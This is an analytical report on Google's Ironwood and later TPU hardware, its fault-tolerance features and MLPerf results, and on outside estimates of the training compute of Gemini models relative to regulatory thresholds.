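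Google certainly trained Gemini 3 on TPUs. It is a reasonable guess that it used Ironwood, but Google has not confirmed this, so any calculation of the run's compute from the size of an Ironwood pod depends on an unconfirmed assumption.

### What Ironwood adds for long runs

Whatever its role in Gemini 3, Ironwood has hardware to address problems that interrupted earlier Gemini runs, such as silent data corruption. Each matrix unit contains a self-test engine that runs test patterns at the factory, before the chip enters service, and during operation.

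Some errors appear only at a certain voltage or temperature, or with particular data, so a scheduled test can miss them. To catch these errors, the vector unit repeats operations at random. Each instruction has slots for several operations, and the repeats use slots that would otherwise be empty. Work from odd-numbered lanes runs again on even-numbered ones. Jouppi and colleagues report no loss of speed.

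Changing lanes makes it less likely that a fault gives the same wrong result twice, because a neighboring lane probably won't have the same defect. However, the method samples only some operations and does not cover the matrix units, which do most of the arithmetic in training.

Ironwood pods also have room for spare cubes. A job with 2,048 chips needs 32 cubes, so four such jobs use 128 of the pod's 144 cubes. The other 16 can replace cubes that break. Jouppi and colleagues give this as a reason why the pod has 9,216 chips rather than 8,192, the nearest power of two.

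Vasudev and Pichika calculate how much of the pod a large job can rely on. One failed chip or link is enough to make a cube unusable for such a job. If each cube works with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least *k* of the 144 work is the sum of

C(144, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)¹⁴⁴⁻ⁱ

for every *i* from *k* to 144, where C(144, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* cubes. They look for the largest *k* that keeps this chance at 95% or more and get 130 cubes, or 8,320 chips. For 99% they give 125 cubes, which is exactly 8,000 chips. In a 30-day month, a job that needs 130 cubes would be short of them for up to 36 hours, and one that needs 125 for up to about seven.

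The figure of 130 implies that each cube is healthy about 94% of the time. With 16 hosts per cube, each host, together with its four chips and their links, would be healthy about 99.6% of the time. All 144 cubes would be healthy at once only about 0.01% of the time, so Google can't plan on using every chip in a pod for a long run.

The 99% figure does not fit the same calculation. With *p* near 94%, the formula gives 127 or 128 cubes, not 125. Google may have rounded down to 8,000 chips or added a safety margin. It may also have allowed for cubes failing together, since several can share a power supply or cooling system. The formula treats failures as independent, and shared failures would cause many cubes to be down at once more often than it predicts.

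These percentages also don't measure goodput, since a job still loses time when one of its cubes fails, even if a spare is waiting. Researchers can use the cubes outside the main job for experiments and inference, and the working chips in a damaged cube remain available for smaller jobs.

### Benchmark results from November 2026

MLPerf Training is an industry benchmark in which companies measure how long their systems take to train a given model to a given accuracy. In the round published on November 16, 2026, Google (2026) submitted 10 results on a mixture of Ironwood TPUs and NVIDIA GPUs. (A Chinese news report, Eastmoney's *谷歌云公布了第七代Ironwood TPU的10项测试结果* (2026), credits all 10 to Ironwood, but Google's own summary is the better source.)

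The most relevant result is for reinforcement learning, which Google expanded in training Gemini 2.5 and also used for Gemini 3 Pro. In the new MLPerf test, a model learns to write better code by generating attempts and training on the outcomes. Google ran generation and training at the same time, because alternating between them leaves the training chips idle while other chips generate. Eastmoney reports that 640 Ironwood chips reached the target in 18.02 minutes and that the training chips spent less than 3% of the time waiting.

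NVIDIA was faster, finishing in 10.44 minutes on 1,024 of its new Vera Rubin GPUs, according to an AI-generated summary at the top of its post (NVIDIA, 2026). The summary almost certainly refers to the same test, since only one of the round's seven benchmarks involves reinforcement learning. Multiplying chips by minutes gives about 11,500 chip-minutes for Ironwood and 10,700 for Vera Rubin, a difference of 8%. This comparison is crude because larger systems usually lose some efficiency and the chips differ in price and power use. NVIDIA also had the fastest times on the other six benchmarks, including one in which it used 10,240 GPUs to train DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters.

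These tests are weak evidence of how Ironwood would cope with a full Gemini run. The reinforcement-learning test used only 10 cubes' worth of chips, about 7% of a pod. At one fault per chip per year, the rate that the Decoupled DiLoCo Team assumed in its simulations, the chance of any interruption in 18 minutes on that many chips would be about 2%, whereas Gemini 2.5's training was interrupted several times an hour.

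### Gemini 4 and TPU 8t

Google has since moved on to an eighth generation of chips, with TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference. Vasudev and Pichika write that their method of planning around healthy cubes is also the blueprint for this generation. In November, Vahdat (2026) announced two more versions in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*. The 8tx uses the same silicon as the 8t but has AMD host processors and a different network. Google Cloud's round-up, *What's new in AI infrastructure and orchestration in November* (2026), presents the 8tx as a system for confidential inference and fine-tuning in regulated industries, not for training a new Gemini.

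There is even less evidence about Gemini 4, the newest family, than about Gemini 3. In the same round-up, Google Cloud says it is opening Pathways, the software "behind Gemini", to customers on its Kubernetes service. That description presumably covers Gemini 4, but it doesn't identify the chips. TPU 8t is an obvious candidate, and Ironwood is another.

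## Outside estimates of training compute

Google has not published the training compute of any Gemini model in this table, or most of the figures needed to calculate it. A dash means Google has given no figure.

| Model | Chip | Pods | Duration | Utilization | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | TPU v4 | several, no number | — | — | — | — |
| Gemini 2.0 | Trillium | — | — | — | — | — |
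| Gemini 2.5 | TPU v5p | "multiple" | — | — | — | — |
| Gemini 3 Pro | TPU, no generation | — | — | — | — | — |

A few of Google's disclosures come close to what an estimate of training compute needs. The *Gemini* report gives parameter counts for the two Nano models (1.8 billion and 3.25 billion), but not for Pro or Ultra. The *Gemini 2.5* report gives the share of time the chips spent computing (93.4%), but not their utilization. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a document for the EU, describes the Gemini 3 Pro family's training data, but the EU's form asks for the amount of data only as a broad range, which is too imprecise for the calculation.

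### Three methods

The most widely used outside estimates come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute with a public database of AI models. Epoch AI uses three methods to estimate training compute.

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

compute = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds.

Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30–50% as the usual utilization for large training runs, so a guess of 40% is probably off by no more than a quarter. The number of chips and the number of days are much harder to guess, so this method can't be used for Ultra, Gemini 2.0 or Gemini 2.5. For Gemini 3 Pro, the peak speed is also unknown because Google has not confirmed which chip the model was trained on.

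Another method counts the arithmetic directly:

compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

In mixture-of-experts models such as Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, only the parameters that a token uses count as active. Epoch prefers this method when it has the figures because it doesn't require guessing utilization. Both figures are missing for the large Gemini models.

The Gemini Team's method for choosing token counts gives a partial clue to Ultra's training compute. For its largest models, the team followed the approach of Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), who studied how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training data and found a ratio of roughly 20 tokens per parameter. If Ultra used that ratio and had *P* parameters, its training would have taken 6 × *P* × 20*P* = 120*P*² FLOP, so the parameter count alone would determine its compute. A total of 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP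 would then imply about 680 billion parameters and 13.5 trillion tokens. Nobody outside Google knows *P*, so this formula can't be used to check the total. Because the formula squares *P*, a leaked parameter count that was wrong by a factor of two would make the compute estimate wrong by a factor of four.

The last method estimates compute from benchmark scores. Epoch takes models with known compute and, for each benchmark, fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute. It then finds the compute at which each curve matches the unknown model's score, and takes the median over all the benchmarks. This requires no disclosure from Google, but the comparison models must turn compute into scores about as efficiently as Gemini does. Training methods improve every year, so Epoch left out models less efficient than Meta's Llama 3 family.

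Epoch tested the method by withholding the known training compute of some models and estimating it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴. The estimate for the largest Llama 3 model was closer, at 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP compared with a true 3.8 × 10²⁵.

### Gemini 1.0 Ultra

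Outside estimates for Ultra rely on two chip counts, neither of which comes from Google. Epoch's notebook for the model cites SemiAnalysis, a chip industry newsletter, for the claim that Google could have used two groups of seven pods, which would total 57,344 chips. The notebook also quotes a report in The Information, a technology publication, that Google had amassed 77,000 TPU v4 chips "for the Gemini effort".

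Suppose that the run lasted 100 days at 40% utilization. Both numbers are assumptions. At 275 teraFLOP/s per chip, the two counts give

57,344 × 275 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

77,000 × 275 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Allowing for Ultra's 97% goodput would take only 3% off either total.

Both counts may be right. A total of 77,000 chips would fill 18.8 pods, an odd size for a single run, and "the Gemini effort" could easily include chips for Pro, experiments and spares. If it does, the smaller count is the better one for Ultra. But SemiAnalysis described what Google could have used, which is weaker evidence than a report of what it did use.

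Published estimates are similar. Epoch's current estimate, based on hardware and benchmark evidence, is 5 × 10²⁵, which it rates "low-precision". In a June 2024 chart, SemiAnalysis placed Ultra at about 7 × 10²⁵. The same chart put the largest Llama 3 model, then unreleased, at about 5 × 10²⁵, which was roughly a third too high. SemiAnalysis had earlier forecast, in *Google Gemini Eats The World* (Patel and Nishball, 2023), that Google would exceed GPT-4's pre-training compute five times over by the end of 2023. Using Epoch's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, that would have been about 10²⁶.

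Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI training compute, prefers an estimate of 8 × 10²⁵ and found what looks like a mistake in Epoch's notebook. The text gives a training time of three to six months, but the code uses one to six. Using three to six months raises the hardware estimate from 6 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. Nesov also objects that the notebook's utilization of 40–60% is too high. Going from 50% to 40% would lower the 10²⁶ estimate to 8 × 10²⁵.

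Nesov reached that figure differently, however. SemiAnalysis's 14 pods and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP imply about four months of training at 40% utilization. Four months on 77,000 chips would give about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Nesov chose a figure between the two. Because the duration comes from SemiAnalysis's total, Nesov's estimate isn't independent support for that total. The three estimates differ by a factor of only 1.6, but they rely on the same few reports, so an error in those reports would affect more than one estimate. Epoch's own figure also seems to have changed considerably. Nesov points to a forecasting question that recorded it as 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in February 2024.

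### The same calculation for later models

For later models, there isn't even a leaked chip count. The next table shows how much compute various amounts of hardware would deliver, in units of 10²⁵ FLOP. The middle column uses the assumptions from the Ultra calculation, and the outer two show how much the results change under different assumptions.

| Hardware | 60 days at 30% | 100 days at 40% | 180 days at 50% |
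|---|---|---|---|
| 14 TPU v4 pods | 2.5 | 5.5 | 12 |
| 77,000 TPU v4 chips | 3.3 | 7.3 | 16 |
| One v5p pod | 0.64 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Ten v5p pods | 6.4 | 14 | 32 |
| 100,000 Trillium chips | 14 | 32 | 71 |
| One Ironwood pod (BF16) | 3.3 | 7.3 | 17 |

Google trained Gemini 2.5 on "multiple" v5p pods. The middle assumptions give 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for two pods, about half of the 14-pod figure for Ultra, and 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for ten. The range widens if the other assumptions also vary. Ten pods running for 180 days at 50% utilization would supply 25 times as much compute as two pods running for 60 days at 30%, and "multiple" could also mean more than ten. Epoch AI has the same problem when developers report only "months" of training or "trillions" of data points, and it marks many such entries as speculative.

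Nesov estimated Gemini 2.0's training compute at 6 × 10²⁶ to 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, assuming that Google had several clusters of 100,000 Trillium chips and connected two or three of them for pre-training. Each cluster would contribute about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Remarks by Google's Jeff Dean suggested to Nesov that the company might be able to do this. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had talked about scaling compute tenfold per generation, and ten times Nesov's figure for Ultra is 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov was unsure whether a run that large would have produced Gemini 2.0 Pro or an unannounced Ultra model.

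Nesov's estimate seems high. The roughly 14,000 Trillium chips that suited a batch of 4 million tokens in the earlier example would deliver only 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Larger batches would allow more chips, but his estimate requires 200,000 to 300,000. It is a reasonable guess at what Google could have attempted with several such clusters, but there is very little evidence that Google actually did this.

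It also appears to clash with Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), according to which the first model in Epoch's data above 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, two months after Gemini 2.0. But that statement covers only models for which Epoch has a compute estimate, and in 2023 that was 44 of the 70 notable base models. Epoch has no estimate for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists only as an experimental release. Epoch believes the model exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, given its scores and Google's resources, but does not say by how much. About 31,500 Trillium chips at 40% utilization would have been enough to pass 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, so Gemini 2.0 could have passed that threshold before Grok-3 and still been far below Nesov's range.

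Epoch AI has no training compute figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (Jun 2025)* and *Gemini 3 Pro* give capability scores of 146 and 153, respectively, on an index that combines many benchmarks. The institute's overview lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but that comparison leaves out Gemini models that have no estimate. Epoch AI based the Grok 4 figure on what it knew about Grok-3 and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up.

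Gemini 3 Pro's training compute is easier to cap than to estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts Google DeepMind's total compute in December 2025 at the equivalent of 1.58 million NVIDIA H100 chips, with a 90% range of 1.0 to 2.5 million. At 989 teraFLOP/s each and 40% utilization, that many H100s would deliver 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, 74 times as much as one Ironwood pod. The compute used for training must be far lower, because the same chips also ran experiments and served users, and the model had already been released by then. The available evidence is therefore consistent with anything from one pod to a few dozen.

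A run longer than the 100 days assumed here would raise these totals, but there is probably a practical limit to its length. Epoch AI argues that training for more than about nine months, or 2.7 times the length assumed here, makes little economic sense.

### Where the estimates can go wrong

The number format affects compute estimates for Ironwood, the only one of these chips with a higher rated speed in FP8 than in BF16. One pod would deliver 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days if Google trained in FP8 and still reached 40% of the peak. Epoch counts FP8 and BF16 operations equally, so it would record twice as much compute as for a BF16 run of the same length and utilization. A run can also mix the two formats.

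Reinforcement learning after pre-training is harder to deal with. The factor of 6 covers tokens that the model learns from. In reinforcement learning the model also has to generate its answers, at 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. If it generates *G* tokens and then trains on *T* of them, the extra compute is

2*PG* + 6*PT*,

where *P* is the number of active parameters. Answers that the model never trains on still cost something. The Gemini Team increased the compute for reinforcement learning in Gemini 2.5 but did not say by how much, so an estimate based only on pre-training tokens would be too low by an unknown amount. The hardware method has the opposite problem if it includes this phase, because chips that generate text spend more of their time waiting for memory and usually fall well short of 40%. Definitions differ as well. Epoch records fine-tuning separately from the main training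 figure, so two careful analysts could publish different totals for the same model simply because one of them included a later phase.

The benchmark method also fails for reasoning models. Gemini 2.5 Pro can work through a problem at length before answering, which raises its scores without more pre-training, so Epoch doesn't use scores to estimate the model's compute. Epoch also chose not to use them for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because that model was newer than those in the comparison and better training methods would have made its compute look larger than it was.

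Estimates based on benchmark scores can also lead to circular reasoning. Epoch derived its figure for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, entirely from benchmark scores, using a method that assumes 1.5 Pro was about as efficient as the models on the fitted curves. Because of that assumption, the figure isn't evidence that Google had learned to train much more efficiently, even though it is less than a third of the figure for Ultra. Epoch warns users to leave such estimates out of any study of how compute affects benchmark scores.

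### Error bands and legal thresholds

Epoch's database has three confidence levels, each with a 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of 31. The level reflects the most uncertain of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size, so the compute estimate may be more certain than the label suggests. Epoch's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP uses different labels, and it does not state an interval for "low-precision", the label it gives Ultra's estimate.

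Epoch's documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate because it relies on secondhand reports about hardware and training time. The evidence for Ultra is similar. But a factor of 31 in either direction from 5 × 10²⁵ gives a range of 1.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.6 × 10²⁷. At 40% utilization, the low end would take three days on 14 pods and the high end almost six years on all 77,000 chips, and neither is believable. If the chip counts are roughly right, the range in the table above, from 2.5 × 10²⁵ to 1.6 × 10²⁶, is a better guide. There is no chip count to narrow the estimates for Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so an error of a factor of 10 or more is quite possible.

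Outside estimates of training compute matter mainly because governments use compute to decide which models to regulate. As Kumar and Manning explain in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), the EU AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The Trump administration dropped that framework in May 2025, but some US state laws use the same threshold.

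The uncertainty hardly matters for the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Every estimate for Ultra is well above it, and two v5p pods would pass it in 60 days at 30% utilization, so Gemini 2.5's main run almost certainly did too. The uncertainty matters a great deal for a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Ultra is probably below that, but correcting the duration in Epoch's notebook would put the hardware estimate at about 10²⁶. Under the 100-day assumptions, Gemini 2.5 would exceed the higher threshold if it trained on eight pods, but not on seven. A run on one Ironwood pod would exceed it in FP8 but not in BF16.

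Google knows its own totals, so this is a problem only for outsiders, including researchers who try to predict how many models will exceed a compute threshold. Kumar and Manning use Epoch's estimate of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Gemini Ultra as the largest run of 2023, which makes it 37% of all the training compute in their data for that year. With Nesov's estimate of 8 × 10²⁵, the share would be 48%. They also cite an April 2025 count of two public models above 10²⁶ FLOP. If Gemini 2.0 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro had both exceeded that threshold without being recorded, the correct count would have been four.
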